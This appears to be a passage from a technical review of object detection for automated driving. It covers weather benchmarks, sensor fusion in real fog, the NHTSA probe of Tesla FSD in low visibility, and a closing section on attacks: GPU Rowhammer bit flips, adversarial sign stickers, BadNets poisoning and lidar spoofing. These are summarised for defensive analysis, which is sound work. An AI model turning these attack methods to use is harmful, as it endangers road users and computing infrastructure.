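| Nothing | 51.9 | 50.6 | 48.7 | 50.4 |
| Real bad weather | 52.3 | 47.4 | 50.9 | 50.2 |
| Fog formula and drawn rain and snow | 51.5 | 50.7 | 49.6 | 50.6 |
| Weather from a GAN | 50.8 | 49.5 | 48.8 | 49.7 |
| Weather from style transfer | 52.1 | 51.2 | 49.8 | 51.0 |

Training on real images gave the best results in fog and snow but the worst in rain, and its average result was slightly below that of training on clear images alone. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless conclude that real images work best. The study trained only one detector for each combination, so differences of a point or so may be due to chance.

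All the detectors in the table were also trained with ordinary augmentation, which randomly changes the training images, for example by altering colours, blurring slightly or blending two pictures. This improved the detector trained only on clear images by 1.3 points in fog, 2.8 in rain and 1.5 in snow. No type of synthetic weather added as much beyond that, so an engineer should probably try ordinary augmentation first.

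### Cleaning the image before detection

Engineers can try to remove the weather from the image instead of changing the detector. Dehazing programs estimate how much light scattered by the fog each pixel contains and subtract it, or use a network trained to turn foggy images into clear ones. Other programs look for rain streaks and snowflakes and fill in what is behind them.

Gupta and colleagues tested 17 such methods on the DAWN photographs, with a YOLOv5 detector trained on clear images.

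| Weather | No cleaning | Best method | Worst method | Methods that helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 50.6 | 50.8 | 27.3 | 1 of 6 |
| Rain | 47.8 | 47.3 | 43.2 | 0 of 7 |
| Snow | 47.2 | 47.7 | 45.0 | 1 of 4 |

Only two methods improved the score, and by no more than half a point. Many cleaned images look better to a person. But cleaning can't recover detail that never reached the camera, and a network that invents plausible detail may mislead the detector.

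SPANet, which removes rain, may be more useful than the average suggests. It raised recall from 73.5% to 80.1% with almost no change in precision, although the overall score fell slightly. Finding more of the real objects could be worth that small loss. Gupta and colleagues suggest training the cleaning program and the detector together, so that the program learns to preserve the information the detector needs.

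### From synthetic weather to real weather

Michaelis and colleagues checked their benchmark against real weather by training Faster R-CNN on clear daytime scenes from BDD100k. These are the AP scores:

| Training images | Clear | Rain | Snow | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.8 | 27.6 | 23.6 | 30.0 | 21.5 |
| Stylised only | 20.9 | 21.0 | 18.7 | 24.0 | 16.8 |
| Both | 27.7 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 30.0 | 22.5 |

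They conclude that performance on synthetic corruptions is connected to performance in real conditions. Training on ordinary and stylised images together worked best in both, but the benefit was much smaller in real conditions. Combined training raised the score by 41% on the corrupted Cityscapes images but by only 2.5% in real snow and 5% at night. Stylised training alone beat ordinary training on the corrupted Cityscapes images but was nearly five points worse in real snow.

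The real weather was mild, which explains part of the difference. Many images labelled "rainy" show only a wet road, so a drop from 27.8 to 27.6 isn't evidence that detectors cope well with heavy rain. Michaelis and colleagues also count Foggy Cityscapes as a test of real-world conditions, but its fog is also generated by a formula.

Rothmeier and colleagues made a more direct comparison by adding effects to clear training images and measuring the benefit on test sets of mostly real photographs. Training with simulated fog raised Faster R-CNN's score in fog from 49.2 to 51.3, about half the gain from Midjourney's foggy scenes. The fog test set included some simulated fog, which may have favoured both methods. Training with snowflakes drawn by a modified version of the benchmark's software raised the score in snow only from 53.7 to 53.8.

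Fog is probably the easiest of the three to imitate, because a simple physical law describes most of what it does to an image. Snow drawn onto an image leaves out the snow on the road, on parked cars and on the lens, which also changes how a scene looks. Vassilev and colleagues also drove a real car with a camera and found that recognition worsened broadly as their simulations had suggested, but they ran far fewer real tests than simulated ones. A carmaker whose system fails in simulated fog has good reason to test it in real fog before including fog in the operational design domain, but a pass in simulated snow is much weaker evidence of how the system will perform in real snow.

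## Detection in real fog, snow and rain

Real fog is harder for engineers to find than simulated fog is to produce. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that thick fog occurs during only 0.01% of typical driving in North America. That is about two minutes a year for someone who drives an hour a day. A million such cars would still spend a combined 100 hours or so in thick fog every day.

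### Two winter drives

The researchers, from Mercedes-Benz, the vision company Algolux, Ulm University and Princeton, drove a test car through Germany, Denmark, Sweden and Finland in 2019. They made two trips of two weeks each, covered 10,000 kilometres and collected 1.4 million frames at ten frames per second. That is about 39 hours of recording, too little to cover the whole distance. Heavy fog, snow and rain were rare even on these winter trips.

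The car carried more kinds of sensor than most research vehicles:

| Sensor | Resolution or range | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Two colour cameras | 1920 × 1024 pixels | Lose contrast in fog, noisy in the dark |
| Gated camera (near-infrared, with its own laser flash) | 1280 × 720 pixels | No colour, narrower view |
| Two lidars | 100 and 120 metres | Droplets and flakes reflect the laser |
| Radar | 200 metres, 1 degree | Too coarse to show shapes |
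| Thermal camera | 640 × 480 pixels | Low resolution |

People sorted one frame in every hundred by weather and content. Most of these showed good weather, so the researchers searched the recordings for more frames in bad weather. The final labelled set has roughly 12,000 frames, about half of them in fog, snow or rain. About 5,500 frames are clear, 1,000 are in light fog (visibility below a kilometre), 1,000 are in dense fog (below 100 metres) and 4,000 are in snow or rain.

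The dataset has about 100,000 labelled objects, but some important groups are very small. According to Bijelic and colleagues' 2020 supplement, the dense-fog frames contain 1,841 cars, 700 pedestrians and only 47 cyclists. Just 34 frames in the whole labelled set are tagged for sun glare.

The selection also makes the test easier than real driving. The researchers discarded frames in which snow or dirt covered a sensor, though cars have to cope with that too. Annotators could label only objects that at least one sensor showed. They first labelled objects in the combined lidar and radar points, out to 80 metres, then added those visible in the camera images. A car that fog hid from every sensor therefore has no label, and missing it doesn't lower a detector's score.

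The team also recorded 35,000 frames in a fog chamber, a building with artificial fog, and labelled 1,500 of them. Pedestrians, a cyclist and a car moved through six scenes, by day and by night, at visibilities of about 30, 40 and 50 metres. The chamber could also produce rain, but the limited water supply allowed only a few rain recordings.

### How weather affects each sensor

In fog, a camera image loses contrast with distance, and simulations model this loss with an exponential formula. The researchers tested the formula in the chamber by photographing dark, medium and bright targets at measured distances. The brightness followed the formula from 9 metres onwards. At shorter distances, the targets weren't fully inside the beam of the car's headlamps, which were the only light.

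The same formula describes much of the effect of rain and snow on an image. A particle is individually visible only if its image is at least one pixel wide. The *ZeroScatter Supplement* (2021), from a related project with a similar camera, calculates the maximum distance at which this happens as focal length × particle size / pixel size. With an 8-millimetre lens and 3-micrometre pixels, a 2-millimetre raindrop is visible up to about 5 metres away and a 3-millimetre snowflake up to about 8. Beyond that, drops and flakes blend into a haze that looks like fog. Software that simulates rain and snow by drawing only streaks and flakes therefore leaves out a large part of the effect.

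Fog affects lidar more than cameras because the laser light has to cross it twice. Bijelic and colleagues calculate the greatest distance at which a lidar can still detect a target as

maximum distance = ln((L + g) / n) / (2β),

where L is the strength of the return in clear air, g is the amplification, n is the weakest signal the lidar can register and β is the density of the fog. (The supplement prints the fraction upside down, which would give a negative distance.) For one of their lidars, g is 0.45 and n is 0.04. At a visibility of 50 metres, β is about 0.06 per metre. A bright target with an L of 0.9 is then detectable up to 29 metres away, and a dark one with an L of 0.1 up to 22 metres. This fits the limit of about 25 metres that the researchers observed in fog of that density.

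More laser power would hardly help, because detection distance grows only with the logarithm of the signal. Doubling L + g adds less than 6 metres. A car at 48 kilometres an hour needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt, so in such fog the lidar detects an obstacle at about the point where the car must already be braking.

Lidar can also register false points in fog. If droplets reflect enough light, the sensor records a point inside the fog and misses the object behind it. Snowflakes and raindrops cause similar false points.

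Radar waves are millimetres long and scatter little in fog. But at 100 metres, one degree of resolution corresponds to 1.75 metres, roughly the width of a car, so a pedestrian next to a parked van may not show up separately. The radar also reported at most 100 targets at a time and did not report their height.

A gated camera avoids some of the scattered light by sending out a laser flash and opening its shutter only when light from a chosen distance is due back. For an object 50 metres away, this is about 333 nanoseconds after the flash. Light reflected by nearby droplets arrives earlier, while the shutter is closed. The camera combines several exposures, each for a different range of distances, which also shows how far away objects are. The laser light still fades on its way through the fog and back.

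### Weighting sensors by information content

A network that combines sensors is usually trained on clear-weather data, in which the camera and lidar readings are consistent. In fog the readings conflict, and the network hasn't been trained to judge which sensor is more reliable. Bijelic and colleagues wanted a network that could judge this for each part of the image without any training on bad weather.

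The network receives the colour image, the gated image, the lidar points and the radar targets. The researchers first project them all into the camera's frame, so that the same pixel position means the same direction in every stream. Each lidar point becomes a pixel with a distance, a height and a signal strength. Because the radar can't measure height, the researchers copy its readings up and down the image. Pixels without a measurement are set to zero. The network doesn't use the thermal camera.

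The next step is to calculate the entropy of each small patch of 16 × 16 pixels, a measure of how varied its values are:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of pixels with a given value, and the sum covers all 256 possible values.

| Patch of 256 pixels | Entropy |
|---|---|
| All the same grey | 0 bits |
| Half dark, half bright | 1 bit |
| Four values, equally common | 2 bits |
| Every value exactly once | 8 bits |

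A patch of uniform fog has low entropy, and a patch with the edge of a car has higher entropy. A small convolution turns the entropy values into weights, and a sigmoid keeps them between 0 and 1. The network multiplies each sensor's activations by these weights. If the camera gets a weight of 0.2 in one corner of the image and the gated camera gets 0.9, the gated camera has much more influence on what the network detects there. The four branches exchange information in this way at several depths, so each can use information from the others before the network predicts any boxes.

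The training data are all from clear weather, but they include day and night. A colour camera loses information in the dark while lidar doesn't, so the network can still learn that one sensor sometimes fails while another works. The researchers also switched off sensor streams at random, with a probability of 0.5, and set the entropy of those streams to zero.

A weakness of entropy as a guide is that random noise also has high entropy, so the last row of the table could be a patch of pure noise.

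### Results in real weather

The table gives the AP for cars at the middle of three difficulty levels. All these detectors trained only on clear weather.

| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four sensors, weighted by entropy | 85.6 | 88.0 | 81.5 | 83.7 |
| Same network without entropy | 80.3 | 81.1 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Four sensors, joined at the end | 78.0 | 78.7 | 68.5 | 75.3 |
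| Four sensors, joined at the start | 76.6 | 78.2 | 69.2 | 73.7 |
| AVOD-FPN (camera and lidar) | 58.7 | 52.5 | 26.3 | 51.9 |
| Colour camera only | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| Gated camera only | 62.0 | 69.6 | 66.8 | 61.3 |
| Lidar only | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
| Radar only | 8.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 11.0 |

The most useful result is that in dense fog, both detectors that combined four sensors by simple fusion scored at least nine points lower than the colour camera alone, presumably because they had learned to rely on lidar points that were now missing or false.

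Entropy-weighted fusion was the best method in every column of this table, but it led the camera by only 3.2 points in dense fog. For the easiest cars, the camera was slightly ahead there, by 87.9 to 87.7. The paper's headline gain of 9.69 points in dense fog is over one of the simple fusion networks, on those easy cars. At the middle difficulty level, the entropy weighting added 6.9 points in light fog, 5.3 in clear weather and 4.2 in dense fog. It therefore seems to be a good way of combining sensors in general, although Bijelic and colleagues write that it helps especially under severe distortion.

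The camera scored higher in dense fog than in clear weather, whereas simulated fog with a visibility of about 150 metres halved the score of Faster R-CNN on Cityscapes. Bijelic and colleagues attribute the camera's result to differences between the scenes. In bad weather, there may be fewer cars and larger gaps between them, so fewer are hidden. The labels probably matter too, because simulated fog keeps the labels of distant cars that are no longer visible, while the real foggy frames have no labels for such cars. It is therefore safer to compare detectors within a column than to compare one detector's scores in different weather.

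Two methods for adapting the camera detector to bad weather scored slightly lower than the ordinary detector in dense fog, even though they learn from unlabelled bad-weather images, which should have given them an advantage. One of them translates clear images into bad-weather ones. It learned to turn black roads white and green trees grey, but not to hide distant cars in fog.

The full network processed 22.6 frames per second on four V100 graphics processors, one for each sensor. The V100 is the data-centre chip used in the neutron-beam tests. That speed is 44 milliseconds per frame, longer than the 33 milliseconds available at 30 frames per second. The researchers hadn't optimised the program or tried numbers with fewer bits, so a production version could need much less computing power.

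### When a sensor drops out or misleads

The supplement reports how removing one sensor from the full network affected the score at the three difficulty levels, from easy to hard.

| Removed | Clear | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | −0.2, −0.4, −0.8% | −1.2, −2.3, −3.0% | −0.5, −1.1, −1.3% |
| Gated camera | −0.5, −1.9, −2.9% | −3.8, −6.3, −8.7% | −1.3, −4.1, −4.0% |
| Lidar | −1.0, −0.9, −2.0% | +3.8, +6.1, +6.3% | −0.3, −1.3, −1.4% |

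Losing any one of these sensors in clear weather did little harm, as redundancy should ensure. In dense fog, however, the network did better without lidar. The entropy weighting is supposed to reduce the influence of a sensor that is no longer useful, but it evidently didn't reduce lidar's influence enough. False points from droplets may be varied enough to count as information, and the network had never seen them in training.

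A sensor that fails completely is therefore easier to handle than one that keeps sending bad data. The network's training included missing streams, and software can easily detect an empty stream. Cluttered lidar data are harder to detect because they still resemble normal lidar data. An engineer could add a rule that ignores lidar in thick fog, but the car would then need another way to detect the fog.

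The table doesn't cover two sensors failing together. Colour cameras, gated cameras and lidar all depend on light of similar wavelengths, so heavy snow can degrade all three at once and leave only the radar, which scored 11 on its own. That score understates what radar can do for safety, because AP depends on accurate boxes. A radar reading of something solid standing in the lane 60 metres ahead is a good reason to brake, even if the system can't draw a box around it.

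### More recent recordings

Much of the newer data from real fog is for estimating distance, not testing detection. Ulm University's *Welcome to the DENSE datasets* describes an extension of the original recordings with about 130,000 gated-camera samples. Researchers normally check distances against lidar, but the lidar data were too cluttered in dense fog and snowfall, so the network that estimates depth had to be trained on the gated images alone. Princeton University's *Adverse Weather Driving Datasets* lists another fog dataset, ScatterNeRF, which addresses the same problem with precise laser-scanner measurements of scenes in a fog chamber.

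*Estimating Fog Parameters From a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) adds 34,000 pairs of camera images from more than 40 minutes of driving in real fog, along with recordings of the same routes in clear, overcast weather. This allows a comparison closer to the like-for-like ones possible in simulation, although the traffic will have been different. The paper's method estimates fog density while the car is moving. A car could use this estimate to calculate how far ahead is visible and slow down enough to stop within that distance.

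### Tesla crashes in poor visibility

Tesla took the opposite approach to Bijelic and colleagues, and in mid-2021 began to switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying that the company turned radar off because vision had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier. The results for simple fusion show that an extra sensor can make detection worse, but in the entropy-weighted network, radar improved the scores in all weather, most of all in dense fog.

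Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver has to supervise it. On 17 October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation of FSD in reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) estimates that the investigation covered 2.4 million vehicles. It initially involved four crashes. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, an article on a consumer complaints site, says that a 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian in one crash and that the other three involved Model 3 cars, with one alleged injury.

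NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. By then it covered 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, which had killed one person and injured another. NHTSA was looking into six more incidents. According to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, the agency must carry out an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall. It has not yet concluded that the cars have a defect.

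The 2024 allegation was that the system failed to react appropriately to poor visibility. In 2026, FSD was instead alleged to have failed to detect its own degraded state and warn the driver. Tesla had introduced a degradation detection system for this purpose when it moved to cameras alone.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

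Tesla began developing an update to the degradation software on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which doesn't mean it would have prevented them. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and the updated version, and in March 2026 it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

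Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes in 3.2 million vehicles would require knowing how far the cars drove with FSD in poor visibility. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

### What the regulator wants to know

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. NHTSA asked for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise that its view is degraded, and how long after that it alerts the driver. These figures would be far more informative than a crash count. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres a second, so a driver alerted one second before a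 crash has no realistic chance of avoiding it.

The request leaves out conditions the car can deal with itself, such as ordinary rain with the wipers on or darkness with the headlights on. It covers crashes where FSD was active at any time in the 15 seconds before impact, so a crash still counts if the system switched itself off just beforehand.

One request in the letter concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system, but the letter doesn't describe the document's contents, and the title alone isn't proof of those limits.

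NHTSA also wants to know why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. One possible reason is false alarms. Thick fog is so rare that, as with hardware faults, even a fairly accurate monitor could raise mostly false alarms, and drivers will soon find a loud one annoying. Glare and dust are probably more common, which would make more of the alarms genuine. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the numbers of correct and false alarms, which would show whether false alarms were a real problem.

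False braking creates a similar conflict. The easiest way to reduce it is to require more confidence before the car reacts, but fog also lowers the confidence of correct detections. In its letter, NHTSA asks which changes Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they made the cars miss more real objects. On the day it sent the letter, NHTSA also closed an investigation it had opened in 2022 into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency cited a low demonstrated hazard.

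Tesla's public claims are much more confident. During an earnings call in April 2025, the company said that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. NHTSA has asked for a technical description and test results. In the same letter, it quotes a Tesla post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Musk that it "can operate in all conditions", and asks whether each is accurate. A video of one successful drive through snow can't answer that, because one drive is too short a test to show how often the system fails. NVIDIA's short beam test couldn't show a failure rate below 10 FIT for the same reason.

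The investigation was still under way in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

### When nobody can take over

A warning is useful only if the driver is ready to respond. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was beyond its limits or that they had to intervene. Digital Trends describes a later crash in California, apparently unrelated to weather, in which a Tesla hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD switched on, but investigators hadn't confirmed that it was active.

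Some cars no longer have a driver to warn. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026 with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit the same day into how Tesla certified them under federal safety standards. A car without controls can't hand over to a passenger in fog. It has to detect when its view is too poor, and then slow down or stop somewhere safe while it can still see well enough to find such a place.

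## Deliberate faults and deceptive inputs

An attacker can search for the most harmful bit, pattern or moment and repeat whatever works, whereas hardware faults, labelling mistakes and fog are not targeted. The weak points an attacker finds are often familiar ones, such as the top exponent bit of a weight or a gap in the training data.

### Flipping bits in a shared graphics card

A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge. If a program accesses one row of memory cells very often, charge can leak from neighbouring rows until a bit there flips. Researchers had studied this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for about a decade. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to demonstrate it on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's A6000 for workstations. They found eight bits they could flip and used four of them to attack five image classifiers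 with 16-bit weights.

The table shows the classifiers' accuracy before the attack and after a flip in one of two positions.

| Classifier | Before | After a flip in the top exponent bit | After a flip in a mantissa bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.66% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.22% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.88% |

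The images belong to 1,000 classes, so random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. A second flip in the top exponent bit cut ResNet50's accuracy to 0.02%. These are the worst results of 50 attempts, each on a different weight. But eight attempts were enough, on average, to destroy more than 99% of a network's accuracy, and all 50 took about half an hour.

The attack failed on 32-bit weights because none of the bits Lin and colleagues could flip lined up with the top exponent bit. They expect a longer search would find one that does.

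The attacker needed only ordinary user rights and no physical access to the computer, but had to run programs on the same card as the victim. That can happen in a data centre where customers take turns on a card. The victim's weights also had to be in memory cells that the attacker could flip, and ECC had to be off. According to the GPUHammer website, the researchers saw no flips on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre card with a different type of memory. They tested few cards because graphics memory is soldered in place, so each new test requires another expensive card.

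Making a classifier fail completely is easier than making it give a particular wrong answer. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that makes a network give an answer chosen by the attacker when a trigger, such as a sticker, appears in the image. *ROBBIN* (2026) points out that many published backdoor attacks assume the attacker can flip any bit, but in practice only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, and their positions differ between devices. Rowhammer also flips bits that the attacker didn't choose. If one of these is in the exponent of a network weight, the whole network may fail, and its owner would probably notice.

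### What ECC does against an attacker

Error-correcting code (ECC) would have corrected the single-bit flips in the 2025 attack. Systems with this type of card usually leave ECC off because it takes up 6.5% of the memory and, in the researchers' tests, slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. A car could tolerate that slowdown, since YOLOv5 would still finish each frame in the time available.

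The researchers told NVIDIA about the problem in January 2025. In July, the company urged customers to turn on ECC and said the risk varied with the memory device, platform and settings (The Hacker News, 2025). TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* lists the product lines covered by the advice, which include Jetson, NVIDIA's family of small embedded computers.

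A year later, that advice was no longer enough. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) raised the number of flips on the A6000 from 16 per gigabyte to more than 114,000. With so many flips, some fall in the same 16-byte word. ECC cannot repair two flips in a word, and three can cause it to "correct" the word to a wrong value without warning. Across four types of workstation card with ECC off, they found 387 double flips and two triple flips in the parts of memory they tested.

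With ECC on, which was possible only on the A6000, the card had an uncorrectable error about once an hour and needed a reset each time. The attack also gained full control of the host computer, partly because the card kept running briefly after it detected a double bit flip.

Sims writes in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that ECC could only slow an earlier attack by a different group. Lin and colleagues write that ECC was enough to stop every attack on graphics cards before theirs, because those attacks produced too few bit flips. Either way, ECC alone is no longer a reliable defence on these cards.

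A driver update alone doesn't solve the problem. According to a summary of NVIDIA's updated August 2026 guidance by OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for researchers, operators should combine ECC with isolation that stops the card from reaching the rest of the computer's memory. They should also review who shares each card and watch for unexpected resets and memory errors.

### Object detectors and automotive chips

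The 2025 study attacked classifiers, and GPUThor aimed to crash the computer or take control of it. We found no tests from 2025 or 2026 of Rowhammer on an object detector or an automotive graphics chip.

Detectors are probably vulnerable to the same flips, since a stuck top exponent bit in a YOLOv3 weight almost always produced lasting ghost objects in Qutub and colleagues' tests. It is much less certain that an attacker could cause such a flip in a car. A car's computer doesn't normally run outsiders' programs, so the attacker would first have to break into it, for example through another piece of software. An attacker who then gained full control could replace the whole network without flipping bits.

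The computers that train a carmaker's network may be more exposed, especially if the company rents time on shared graphics cards. A corrupted weight in the released version would reach every car that runs it. Ordinary testing would catch a drop in accuracy from 80% to 0.02%, but might miss a backdoor.

### Stickers on traffic signs

A physical adversarial attack changes the scene in front of the camera without tampering with the car's computer. Researchers calculate a pattern that misleads a neural network, print it and stick it on a sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial car on the road, and calls this the first successful physical attack on a commercial system. Most later studies tested only research models.

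In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published attacks on four commercial cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The attacks were meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign. Carmakers don't publish their networks, so the researchers calculated the attack patterns on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, then tested them on the cars. The original papers had reported that such transfers to unfamiliar networks succeeded 51.6% of the time on average.

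The researchers tested each combination three times, and every car recognised the unaltered signs every time. In the table, a car remembers a sign if it still displays the sign at the right place after a minute out of sight of it.

| Car and sign | Remembers the sign | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
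| Car 3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Two of the 30 attacks hid the stop sign in all three runs and the other 28 never worked, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. Success on research models was a poor predictor of which attacks would work on the cars. One of the two successful methods had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original paper. The method with the highest original transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, although its developers had reported success on a commercial vehicle.

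Three runs per combination are too few to rule out occasional successes, because an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks because the original code wasn't public, and a small difference from the original could have made a pattern less effective. They estimate that their results cover at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but that figure counts all sales of five brands, including one they didn't test. Different models from one brand may also use different systems.

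### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

Earlier studies usually averaged an attack's success over many camera frames, so a pattern that hid a sign in half the frames had a success rate of 50%. But a car that remembers signs needs to recognise a sign only once, so an attack that hides the sign has to work for the car's whole approach. For the same reason, an attack that fakes a sign has to fool the car only once.

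Wang and colleagues divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to recognise and store a sign. If an attack works on each stretch with probability p, then

chance of hiding a real sign = p^m

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p)^m.

For an attack that works half the time on each stretch, the results are:

| Stretches | Hiding a real sign | Faking a sign |
|---|---|---|
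| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 3% | 97% |

The researchers applied a version of these formulas to attacks on research models. One attack that hides a sign worked almost every time from 20 to 30 metres away but only 10% of the time from 5 to 10 metres. Its average success rate over all distances was 56.8%, but its estimated chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach was 6.6%. For a method that can either hide a sign or fake one, the estimated chance of success when its patterns were transferred to other networks was 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for faking.

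Memory explains only part of what happened in the car tests. Car 1 resisted all six attacks without such memory, and the only car that missed a stop sign had it. Cars 1 and 2 probably use different networks, so a pattern that fools one may not affect the other. The formulas also treat the stretches as independent, but a network fooled by a pattern at 20 metres will often still be fooled at 15, so the true chance of hiding a sign may be higher than the estimate.

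The cars drove at 5 miles an hour in the tests for safety, which also made the attacks less likely to succeed. If a car needs a second to store a sign, it has about 13 chances to do so over the last 30 metres at that speed, but fewer than three at 25 miles an hour. According to the formula, an attack with a 50% chance of working in each second would hide the sign on fewer than one approach in 10,000 at 5 miles an hour and on about 16% at 25. Hiding attacks might therefore work better on a real road than in these tests, but only if the pattern fools the car's network at least some of the time.

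The researchers didn't try fake signs on the four cars. They also recorded only whether the car displayed the right sign, so the results don't show whether a car would have braked or run through a junction.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can alter the training data can plant a weakness in the detector before the car is built. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic-sign detector on data that included stop signs with a small sticker, mislabelled as speed-limit signs. The detector then misread more than 90% of stop signs that had the sticker, but still recognised ordinary signs about as well as a normally trained detector.

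Random label errors, like those that Schubert and colleagues introduced, lower a detector's overall accuracy, which a test with correct labels can show. Poisoned labels differ from such accidental errors because they all train the detector to follow the same wrong rule, and a test set without the sticker can't reveal it. Loss inspection may not help either, because the predictions of a network that has learned the attacker's rule will match the poisoned labels. A carmaker can reduce the risk by controlling who can change the data, recording every change and having a second group relabel a random sample.

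### Shadows, false echoes and lost frames

Some attacks look like ordinary bad conditions. In *Shadows Can Be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) cast carefully placed shadows on traffic signs and misled a sign classifier on a moving camera more than 95% of the time. The classifier was a research model, and given the results from commercial cars, the same rate shouldn't be expected there. A person would probably notice nothing wrong with the sign. Weather benchmarks can't show that a detector would withstand this kind of attack, because they measure how it copes with typical shadows or fog, while an attacker looks for the shadow that misleads it most.

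Other attacks disturb the sensor directly. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used laser pulses to add false points to a lidar's data. In about 75% of attempts, the detector in Baidu's Apollo driving software reported a nonexistent vehicle close ahead. Camera data could counter the false lidar data if the software that combines them gives the camera enough weight.

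Briefly blinding a camera may be enough to make overtaking fail. In Yuan and Kurdahi's simulations, overtaking often failed when 10% of frames were missing. They didn't simulate an attacker, who could blind the camera just as the car pulls out.

### Why failure rates don't limit an attacker

The rate of random hardware faults and the share that do harm both stay fairly stable from year to year, so engineers can measure them and compare the resulting failure rate with a target such as 10 FIT. Attacks have no such natural rate, because a given attack may never happen, or may happen every day once someone publishes a working method.

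An attacker can make harm more likely than it would be with random faults. A random flip in a 16-bit number hits the top exponent bit about 6% of the time, but an attacker can keep trying until a flip hits that bit. The chance of harm also depends on which weights are faulty. In Schmedding and colleagues' tests, a self-driving agent crashed more than twice as often with faults in its 50 top-ranked weights as with faults in random ones.

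Timing may matter even more. Jha and colleagues confirmed dangerous faults in so few frames that a brief random fault would hit one of those frames less than 1% of the time. An attacker watching the traffic could wait to cause a fault until a pedestrian stepped into the road.

Random-fault calculations often assume that two faults rarely coincide. The A6000 has 48 gigabytes of memory, or about three billion 16-byte words, so two independent random flips have about a one in three billion chance of landing in the same word. The real risk is higher because a single particle can flip neighbouring cells. The GPUThor attack caused two flips in the same word about once an hour.

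Unlike a particle strike, an attack can also affect many cars at once. A pattern that fools one car, such as an altered road sign, will probably fool every passing car with the same camera and software.

### Protections that serve both purposes

Some defences against accidents also make attacks harder, but few work equally well against both.

| Protection | Against accidental faults | Against attackers |
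|---|---|---|
| ECC | Corrects single flips | Stops weak Rowhammer attacks but not the strongest |
| Limits on activations | Remove most huge values | Should blunt flips in the top exponent bit, but not a pattern that keeps values in the normal range |
| A second computer with the same network | Catches a fault in one computer | Makes the same mistake when both see the same sticker |
| Several kinds of sensor | Cover for one another in bad weather | Force the attacker to deceive more than one |
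| Remembering signs | Bridges frames in which the sign is hidden | Hinders hiding attacks but helps fake signs |
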